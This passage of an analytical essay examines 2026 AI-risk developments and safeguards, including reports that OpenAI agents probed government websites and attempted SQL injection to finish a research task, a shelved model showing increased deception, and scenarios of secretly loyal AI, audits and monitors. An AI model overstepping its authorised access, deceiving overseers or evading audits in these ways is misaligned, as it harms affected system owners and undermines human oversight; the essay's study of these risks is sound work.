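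OpenAI faced criticism over its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had closed the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson added that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

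Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate dangers, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team oversees all of them, which could matter for dangers that fall into more than one category. For example, an agent that hacks a website to finish a harmless research task is a problem for both cybersecurity staff and alignment researchers.

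There is more direct evidence that OpenAI rushed its testing. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. According to a *New York Times* report that Görgen summarises, OpenAI employees had warned managers months earlier that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

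Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, criticised how quickly OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. They worried that the model's reasoning had become harder for people to follow, and argued that competition may weaken companies' motive to keep reasoning readable. They work for a rival, so they have an interest in criticising OpenAI, but their argument about competition applies equally to Google DeepMind. They also thought developers could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent from the start.

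In a staff briefing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly considered a future in which one company's self-improving AI gives it overwhelming economic power, which it uses to destroy its rivals' hardware. He called this outcome "terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). But he also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. A company can fear that one developer will come to dominate and still speed up its own work to prevent a rival from doing so.

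### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, for safety reasons, Reuters reported on September 28. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

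OpenAI delayed deployment over safety concerns while Anthropic was level with it and Google was catching up, which is a counterexample to the claim that competition always overrides caution. By contrast, no team in the Intelligence Rising games delayed its final deployment because of imminent safety concerns.

The delay did OpenAI relatively little harm, however. It already had a model that shared first place on Epoch's index, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Holding back would be much harder if a rival were clearly ahead, or if the fault took a year to correct. The decision also came three days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on government websites, when a second embarrassment would have been especially damaging. Nobody outside the company can tell how much this influenced the decision.

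OpenAI's executives applied standards the company had written for itself. If they had launched anyway, the public might not have learned about the test results until customers noticed the deception. The episode is encouraging about loss of control but less so about power concentration, because a few executives made a decision that could affect many people.

### Whether AI is speeding up research

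An intelligence explosion would make a small lead much more valuable, so it matters whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, and whether it has done so equally everywhere. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

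METR concluded, partly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the method.

| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Its overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
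| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when models from all developers count | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

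METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called this guess substantially uncertain because other changes probably contributed in late 2025. If AI accounted for 80 percent of the added speed, Anthropic would have been improving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The reason is plausible, and publishing the details might well have intensified the race. So competition made secrecy look responsible, but the redactions also left the public dependent on METR's and Anthropic's word about how much AI R&D was accelerating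 at Anthropic, one of the most important facts in AI.

Anthropic described its progress more cautiously in public than in private. In August it said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

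Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

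By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more compute and organisational investment.

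By the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less sceptical. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He used the term to mean that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless AI's help grew quickly within a few weeks or he was counting help that speeds up single steps but not the whole process.

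The two companies may really be accelerating at different rates, but they also measured different things. METR estimated how fast models improved on tasks with clear answers, while Google examined the whole research process. AI could make coding ten times faster and still have little effect on total progress if researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments. Say coding takes 20 percent of a project. Making it ten times faster reduces the total time to:

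0.8 + 0.2 / 10 = 0.82

The project then takes 82 percent as long as before, which is a speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

If the difference is real and continues, it could produce a significant lead. After a year, a developer improving at 1.9 times the old rate would be 0.9 years' worth of progress ahead of a rival that started level and improved at the old rate. In October, however, OpenAI's best public model was level with Anthropic's, and Google's had nearly caught up. Either the rivals were speeding up too, or some of Anthropic's advantage was in models it had not released.

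The findings are also relevant to loss of control. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic had already begun to benefit from relying on AI for research, which gives every competitor a stronger reason to let AI build and check its own successors.

### OpenAI's agents on government websites

On June 17, 2026, AI agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident for the research lab Transluce in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, using records from a Portuguese web archive through which the agents had sent their requests. The agents seem to have been trying to find out which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment, a question from a public test of web research.

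At one point the agents started sending the website strange inputs, such as a state numbered −1 or 999. Within 40 seconds they tried *SQL injection*, a basic hacking technique that adds text to a request so that a database ignores its usual filters. The attempt failed. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label that began with "oai", and nearly all of those matched the test question.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed Census Bureau data and two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. OpenAI said it had found no access to accounts or non-public information and no changes to the commission's systems (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The Education Department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

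Transluce told the department about the attempted hack on the same day that OpenAI disclosed it, 100 days after the attempt. Accounts differ on who discovered the rest of the activity. Görgen writes that OpenAI missed the intrusions and Transluce found them, while Huamani and Burke write that OpenAI's continuing review discovered them, with new details from Transluce. In either case, the activity took place without OpenAI's knowledge (Elliott and Huo, 2026), and nobody stopped the agents at the time. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally break into government systems.

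A case in Australia sounds more serious. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, the public health system. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in in August but told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox. Days later it left the case off a published list of incidents. OpenAI also admitted to a new intrusion on September 20, weeks after it announced new safeguards.

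In May and June, agents also sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada while looking for divorce records from the early 1900s, and 13 of the requests contained attempted attacks. Cable and colleagues noticed similarities to OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. They found no case in their data where agents obtained non-public information.

### Whether "loss of control" is the right name

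OpenAI calls these incidents "misaligned model activity". Whether they also count as loss of control depends on which of the published definitions one uses.

| Definition | Does the Education Department incident fit? |
|---|---|
| Developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system (Uuk and colleagues) | Yes. OpenAI apparently neither expected the hacking attempt nor intervened. |
| An operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo unwanted outcomes (Institute for Security and Technology) | Only partly. OpenAI didn't prevent the attempt, but it could presumably have cut off the agents' internet access if it had been watching. |
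| Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible (Bengio and colleagues) | No. The agents did not resist anyone, and the attempt did no known damage. |

OpenAI didn't meet one of the conditions for control that Chin and colleagues set out, because it wasn't finding out what was happening. It could probably still decide what to do and act on the decision. A company in that position has temporarily lost control of particular agents, but not of its AI in general, though even a temporary loss can cause serious harm.

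The agents seem to have broken rules to finish their assigned task, which fits Barak's description of bounded misalignment. Nothing in the records suggests that they wanted power or were trying to escape. But a more skilled agent with better access could do great harm by behaving the same way. The September intrusion also suggests that OpenAI could not fix the problem simply by deciding to.

"Loss of control" is a fair name if it means a limited and temporary failure to direct some agents, but without that qualification it suggests something much worse. "Misaligned model activity" understates the problem because it describes what the models did and leaves out the company's failure to notice.

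### How governments responded

On September 29, President Trump and about 20 executives and investors signed a "morally binding" safety commitment at the White House. It encourages companies to hire outside auditors, who would report to each company's board. Görgen objects that authority over AI went to the same companies that had failed to contain their own incidents. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had been meeting since July to plan their own standards body.

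The companies also had unusual access to politicians. Görgen reports that Amodei dined alone with Trump two days before the signing. The next day, Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader. Such access gives the companies a chance to shape the rules that will restrain them. It is not necessarily sinister, because safety laws need expert advice and the best-informed experts often work for AI companies.

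This is still far from power concentration, meaning power that others can no longer check. Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle regulatory issues, and Congress can still pass a law that the companies dislike. Journalists published the complaints of OpenAI's employees, a prime minister exposed the Medicare incident, and a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. These ordinary checks on a powerful company all still worked, though mostly after the damage or embarrassment.

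Transluce was able to study the agents' requests partly by luck, because they had passed through public web services that kept records. If the agents had contacted the government websites directly, outsiders would have had much less to examine. The agencies might have found the activity in their own logs, but the Education Department seems to have first heard about the attempted hack from Transluce.

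### Coexistence and cause

Anthropic was growing faster than its largest rival when it dropped its commitments to pause, and it later withheld evidence about how quickly its AI was improving. OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index the same autumn it admitted its agents had gone where they shouldn't have. A company can evidently become more powerful while its control over its AI weakens in some respects. Neither trend had come close to its extreme, in which a company or official gains power that nobody else can check, or an AI system permanently escapes human control.

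Both trends occurred in the same companies, but this does not prove that one caused the other. The best evidence for a causal link is the reply that OpenAI's employees reportedly received when they warned about poor monitoring. It connects the poor monitoring to the release schedule, and competition is an obvious reason for a tight schedule. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and a company with no close rivals might still hurry to impress investors. The incidents might also have increased simply because agents had become more capable and companies were running many more of them.

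Companies are difficult to compare because some failures are easier to detect than others. Suppose two developers each have 20 unauthorised intrusions in a year. One labels its agents' requests, so outsiders can trace 16 of the intrusions to it. The other uses no labels, and outsiders trace only 2. The first company looks eight times as careless, although it had no more intrusions than the second and was more open.

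Failures of control might also help concentrate power. If the leading companies respond to incidents by writing standards that only large firms can afford to meet, smaller competitors could drop out. The timing of events in 2026 doesn't show whether this is happening, because the three companies had started to plan their standards body before most of the incidents became public. Comparing similar developers under different levels of competitive pressure, with the same outside investigators looking for failures at each, would provide better evidence.

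## What experts estimate

AI has not led to a takeover, either by humans or by AI itself, so any estimate of how likely either is rests on people's judgment rather than on past cases. These estimates depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

### A 23 percent chance of rule by a few

In the Forethought newsletter essay *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the writer nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of this comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two most likely are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total. Companies are less likely to succeed mainly because officials in their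 own country can notice their growing power and step in.

Governments have some ways to step in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12, 2026. It is less certain that a government would see the danger in time, because a company that used its best AI only internally could hide the AI's capabilities.

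The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A ruler can't lose power because such AI disobeys. The 23 percent therefore leaves out almost all scenarios that combine the two risks, except cases of passive loss of control, where rulers leave too much to obedient AI.

Suppose superintelligence arrives in 100 possible futures and developers solve alignment in 60 of them. The estimate then implies that a tiny group ends up in control in about 14 of those 60. It doesn't cover the other 40, where someone could use AI to seize a country and later lose control of the AI.

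The wording excludes some joint scenarios too. A junta that rules for ten years and then loses everything to its AI has not *ended up* controlling the future, although most people would say that power had been concentrated. The limit of 25 people would also exclude a ruling party whose 200 leaders shared power, though not the committee of 10 to 20 members in the slowdown ending of AI 2027.

### Estimates of loss of control

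People in the AI industry often give a *p(doom)*, their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99 percent or more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who give the same number may therefore be predicting different events, and it is often unclear whether a permanent human dictatorship would count as doom.

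A large 2023 survey of AI researchers also asked about a broad outcome, whether advanced AI would cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave this at least a 10 percent chance. In the same survey, 73 percent expressed substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian misuse of AI. The researchers didn't necessarily think misuse was more likely, since someone can be extremely concerned about a disaster that they think has a 2 percent chance of happening.

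Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The survey included a narrower question about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

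| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures don't measure loss of control directly. Terrorists could kill that many people using perfectly obedient AI, and AI systems could take over without killing many people.

Forecasters thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause 100 billion dollars of damage. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The causes forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Some of those errors could be temporary losses of control, like the faulty security software that locks out its own engineers, but they would fall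 far short of an AI takeover.

### Panels that considered both risks

We found no survey or forecast of the chance that both risks occur. Two panels came fairly close, because each considered risks similar to power concentration and loss of control.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025, asking them the same questions in three rounds. After each round, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, first if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks and then if they made cost-effective efforts.

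| Risk | No new measures | Cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics, or a race | 17% | 7% |

The first two rows use definitions much broader than AI-driven power concentration and loss of control. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines "power centralization" as any concentration of power and resources that leads to unfairly shared benefits and greater inequality. Its definition of misalignment covers AI that acts against ethical standards or human goals, whether or not anybody could stop it.

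"Catastrophic" was just as broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. One expert might have imagined a worldwide dictatorship, while another imagined a few AI companies overcharging their customers by 120 billion dollars. The researchers concede that authoritarian lock-in might belong with disasters that kill over 100 million people.

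The table also can't show whether the same experts feared both risks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, and each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. According to a footnote, the panel didn't assess joint probabilities, and catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. This warning applies to all 24 risks, so it doesn't indicate how strongly these two are connected.

The other panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's, was asked about catastrophe and also about how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, and without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5 percent chance that at least three would.

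These results suggest that rapid progress could be a cause of both risks. Some forecasters argued that it would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. Many, both optimists and pessimists, thought it would leave policy and society less time to adapt. But the figures don't show how much rapid progress adds to the risk of authoritarianism. A forecaster whose best guess is two authoritarian states might still see a 20 percent chance of four, so the unconditional forecast could be nearly as gloomy as the one for rapid progress. A country can also become authoritarian without AI playing a large part, or while thousands of people share power.

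### What two separate estimates say about both

Suppose a forecaster gives power concentration (C) a probability of 30 percent and loss of control (L) a probability of 20 percent, over the same period and under the same assumptions. The chance of both can't be higher than the smaller of the two numbers. It can be zero, because the two add up to less than 100 percent:

0 ≤ P(C and L) ≤ 0.2

If the two risks are independent, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. Without that assumption, the separate estimates are consistent with any figure from 0 to 20 percent.

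| Assumption | Chance of both | Chance of at least one | Chance of C if L occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never occur in the same future | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| They are independent | 6% | 44% | 30% |
| They share a cause, with the numbers below | 9% | 41% | 45% |
| L occurs only in futures where C does | 20% | 30% | 100% |

If the separate estimates for each risk stay the same, a forecaster who believes the two risks tend to occur together should expect fewer bad futures in total, because more of those futures would include both disasters.

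The chance of both outcomes falls towards zero if rulers need AI that works and only people with such AI attempt a takeover. If loss of control happens in just 5 percent of the futures where power becomes concentrated, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 percent. A forecaster who still puts loss of control at 20 percent overall then has to believe that it happens in about 26 percent of the other futures. Someone who finds that too high has to raise the 5 percent or lower the 20 percent.

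A shared cause moves the figure up. Cotra expects that every country's armed forces could eventually depend wholly on AI for protection, and considers this extremely precarious with or without misalignment. If the AI is obedient, whoever commands it could dominate everyone else, and if it is misaligned, nobody may be able to stop it. Say there is a 50 percent chance of such dependence. With it, power concentration has a probability of 50 percent and loss of control 35 percent, and without it, 10 and 5 percent. The overall estimates are still 30 and 20 percent, but if neither risk affects the other once the degree of dependence is settled, the chance of both is:

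0.5 × 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.09

To reach the full 20 percent, loss of control would have to occur only in futures where a few people also gain unchecked power. That might be true if nobody else ever had AI capable of escaping control, or if plotters who couldn't supervise their AI were the only people careless enough to lose control of it. A broad definition of power concentration also increases the overlap, because if a handful of very rich AI companies counts, most AI takeover scenarios start with power concentration.

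Forecasters may also struggle to decide which risk a scenario belongs to. *New 80k problem profile* records that some people object to the distinction because most takeovers will involve both people and AI systems seeking power and will look blurry at the time. For example, if AI keeps a leader in office for its own convenience, one forecaster might count that as a human takeover and another as an AI takeover. If both estimates include a 5 percent chance of this scenario, adding them counts it twice.

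Researchers could avoid much of this guesswork by asking forecasters to divide 100 points among four outcomes: neither risk, power concentration alone, loss of control alone, and both. The 272 experts already divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, so the task would be familiar. Researchers could also ask which risk would come first if both occurred.

### How far to trust the numbers

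The estimate by nonplus mixes gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistent beliefs, but it also lets small errors multiply. If a route to power has four steps and a forecaster gives each a 60 percent chance, the whole route has a 13 percent chance (0.6⁴). At 70 percent per step, that rises to 24 percent. Few people can tell by intuition whether an unprecedented event has a 60 or a 70 percent chance, so nonplus gives wide ranges.

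In a survey of hundreds of experts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the panel's estimate of catastrophic power centralisation runs from 12 to 25 percent. That interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but it doesn't account for mistakes they all share. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this possible bias, and notes that experts disagreed more about some risks, including misalignment and power centralisation, because there is no historical rate to start from.

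Specialists in a subject often give much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, although superforecasters gave the smaller AI disaster a higher probability than the specialists did. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust, because specialists may understand dangers that have no precedent, while superforecasters may remember how seldom predicted disasters happen.

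In a Forecasting Research Institute study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who were sceptical about AI risk and people who were concerned about it examined each other's arguments at length, but their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 stayed about 20 percentage points apart. The researchers expected one of the best short-term tests they had identified to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups agreed more about the next thousand years, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent for severe harm such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about how soon AI will do serious harm and how serious that harm will be.

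Comparisons between estimates in the same survey are probably more trustworthy than any single estimate. An expert who is too pessimistic about everything may still be right that rapid progress makes a catastrophe several times more likely. The reasons behind an estimate can also be more useful than the number, because other people can check them, for example by examining whether a government could see a company's progress and stop it.

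Some of the forecasts can soon be checked. The experts predicted that Americans would report $31 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is rapid and $25 billion if it is slow, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. An accurate forecast would be some reason to trust the panel's other estimates, though being good at predicting fraud may not make the experts good at predicting coups.

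## What safety measures do to each risk

People who fear that AI will escape human control often want fewer people to have access to the best models, while people who fear a dictatorship want wider access. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak treats this as a choice between control and distribution, and expects neither extreme to go well.

Barak thinks people can avoid this choice in some fields, where wide access to AI makes them safer without concentrating power. Hospitals and city halls often can't afford full-time computer security staff, and AI agents could do that work around the clock. In cybersecurity, he would therefore put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he supports restrictions on what models will answer. Because open models keep improving, he sees these restrictions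 mainly as a way to gain time for defences such as screening DNA orders.

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, from June 2026, describes the safer future as one where power is broadly distributed. But in *Our principles*, the company says it can imagine periods when it has to trade away some of people's empowerment. These positions are compatible, but somebody has to decide when an exception is justified.

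### One project or several

The most drastic control measure would be to merge all advanced AI development into one national or international project. Supporters hope that a developer without rivals could work more carefully. But if that project failed, no other developer would have comparable AI to help contain the damage.

Suppose each of three projects has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and a merged project would have the same chance. The risk of catastrophe then depends on whether the other projects can contain one project's failure.

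| | Three projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| **One runaway AI is enough for a catastrophe** | 1 − 0.9³ = 27% | 10% |
| **Any project still in control can contain the others' AI** | 0.1³ = 0.1% | 10% |

Three projects are nearly three times as dangerous as one in the first row and one-hundredth as dangerous in the second. The actual risk is probably somewhere in between. Racing might push each project's risk well above 10 percent, which would strengthen the case for a merger. The projects might also copy one another's methods, and having three would offer no protection if they all had the same flaw.

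Similar reasoning applies to people who want to seize power. With three companies, any of the three chief executives might try, but the other two companies would have strong AI and good reason to resist. A merged project has only one leadership to watch, but nobody outside it would have comparable AI. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues judge that the risk of a coup is significantly higher with only one leading project.

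People who think nobody could contain a runaway AI therefore have the strongest case for a merger. But they also have the most reason to worry about who runs the merged project, because on their view nobody could contain those people either.

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to "coup-proof" any central project. Some of their general recommendations would help with this, such as preventing any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, stopping even senior executives from using versions of the AI without safeguards, and giving the legislature its own technical experts. Licensing the project's models to many companies would spread their use, but the project could still cut all of those companies off.

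In an international project, governments could watch one another. But a country that hosted all the data centres might seize them, so the partners would be safer spreading them across several countries. Governments might also wait before merging AI companies into one project, because they can still merge them later but may be unable to break up a project that has become stronger than its government.

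### Who may use the strongest models

A less drastic step is to restrict who can use the most capable AI. Barak thinks developers can often keep a model widely available if they monitor how people use it. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to use an American model for something illicit. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but has much more to lose if the attempt might expose the whole plan.

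Monitoring can threaten privacy, which Barak regards as one of the strongest defences against totalitarian government. Some customers want developers to keep none of their data, but a developer that keeps no data may miss someone building a biological weapon. Barak proposes letting only AI monitors see the data, with clear rules about what they may report and strict limits on how long they keep it. This protects people only if nobody can secretly change the rules. Otherwise, an official could turn the monitors into a political surveillance system by adding criticism of the president to what they report.

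Barak argues against proposals to reserve the strongest models for national security and the developers' own research, because he considers these the riskiest uses. If a model is reliable enough to help fight a war or train its own successor, he thinks developers should also be able to make it safe enough for the public, though he acknowledges that a model with a billion users faces different attacks. As a compromise, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing models that are too dangerous for general release with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, so that the people who are supposed to check a developer have AI as good as the developer's own.

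Open weights are the strongest form of distribution, but nobody can monitor the people who download a model, so Barak's intelligence officer would have no monitoring to fear. Open models help independent researchers study problems such as secret loyalties, which could make later models safer. They spread power less than they may seem to, because running a model takes compute. The owners of the largest data centres could run millions of copies, while most people could run only a few.

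### Government oversight, transparency and whistleblowers

A government inspector might discover that a company's AI is unsafe or that its executives are planning to seize power. But 80,000 Hours warns that closer oversight of companies could make it easier for government officials to seize power. Inspectors who all answer to the president offer little protection against a president who tries to do so. Davidson and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. Barak notes that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI.

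Rules can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) points out that regulations often backfire, especially when technology is changing quickly. He accepts that some binding government action will be necessary, but wants it to be simple and no more burdensome than it has to be. As the head of Anthropic, he has an interest in light rules, but his warning is reasonable.

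Transparency lets people outside the government check a company too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. All three measurements could help with both risks. For example, if a company suddenly moved most of its compute from customers to internal research, it might be starting an intelligence explosion that it could not control, or keeping its best AI for itself. But detailed information about research can also help rivals go faster.

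A company's numbers are more useful if its employees can safely contradict them. According to 80,000 Hours, stronger whistleblower protections would make it harder for insiders to conspire and for executives to suppress employees' concerns. But these protections work only while the company has human employees who can see what is going on, and there will be few of them if AI replaces most of the engineers.

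### How alignment audits could help with both risks

An alignment audit tests whether an AI system has objectives that its stated purpose doesn't explain. Suppose an AI writes the training program for its developer's next model. It might try to pass on a goal of its own that it has acquired, or it might have secret orders from the chief executive to make the next model loyal to him or her.

An auditor could look for the same signs in both cases. The training program might contain changes that the task didn't require. The AI might behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching, or give reasons that don't match its internal activity. The auditor could recommend delaying the new model without knowing whether a person or an accident is responsible.

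Auditing only the finished model may not be enough. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who replaces the company's staff with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation then passes the loyalty on, until it reaches military AI that can stage a coup. An auditor who examined only the last training run might find only that a seemingly trustworthy model had carried it out. Auditors would need to start with the models built before AI took over the research and check every model that helped build a later one. They would also need to examine the training data and code, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

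Even a fairly good test will produce many false alarms if hidden objectives are rare. Say 1 in 100 models has one, and an audit detects half of those but also raises an alarm about 5 percent of the harmless models. The chance that a model really has a hidden objective, given an alarm, is:

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.09

An executive who dismissed every alarm would be correct in about ten out of eleven cases. Auditors therefore need the authority to keep investigating after an alarm, especially if the executive is a suspect.

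For the same reason, a company can't be the only auditor of its own AI. Its safety team reports to executives who might have planted the loyalty. A government agency would have a similar problem if its leaders wanted AI loyal to them. The safest arrangement is probably several auditors who report to different bodies, so that a plotter would have to deceive or control all of them.

Outside auditors also need good access and the freedom to report what they find. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of its research, but METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, so readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust. However, Anthropic can decide whom to invite back while the arrangement is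 voluntary.

Auditors will probably use AI themselves, which creates another problem if they rely on the developer's models. A plotter could make both a model and its monitor loyal to the same person, giving them the shared secret goal that Barak thinks current systems lack. Auditors would be safer with tools from a competing developer, but these are harder to get if there is only one project.

Finally, a would-be ruler could use a private audit to check that an army of AI systems would obey, which would remove one reason to hesitate before a coup. 80,000 Hours considers audits relatively hard for power-seeking people to misuse, at least compared with detailed accounts of how a coup might work. That view is more convincing if several independent bodies see the audit results.

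### Whether AI should refuse or people should watch

If an audit fails to prevent a plot, the AI might still refuse to take part. The constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train AI to obey the law, and to train the AI systems that assist or replace AI researchers to refuse to plant secret loyalties. Such refusals could restore a safeguard that is lost when AI replaces soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

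Barak shares the aim and calls the constitution's section thoughtful, but he thinks relying on an AI's character to prevent concentrations of power is "doomed to fail". One of his reasons is moral. He believes Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance improved civil liberties, but he would not want an AI to decide to leak classified information. He thinks it would be deeply undemocratic for a company to design an AI that could make that decision.

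His other reasons are practical. Unlike a human official, who can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, an AI system in a secure government facility sees only what its users show it, so it may not be able to tell an ordinary order from part of a coup. Armed forces also need systems that behave predictably, and will press developers for versions that refuse less. The safeguard might therefore be weakest where a coup is most dangerous.

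Barak would rather use AI to watch the people in power. An AI monitor could be given access to far more classified material than any human inspector, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards. Officials couldn't hide wrongdoing by burying it under thousands of documents. Legislatures, journalists and citizens would need powerful AI too, and democratic institutions would decide how the government could use it.

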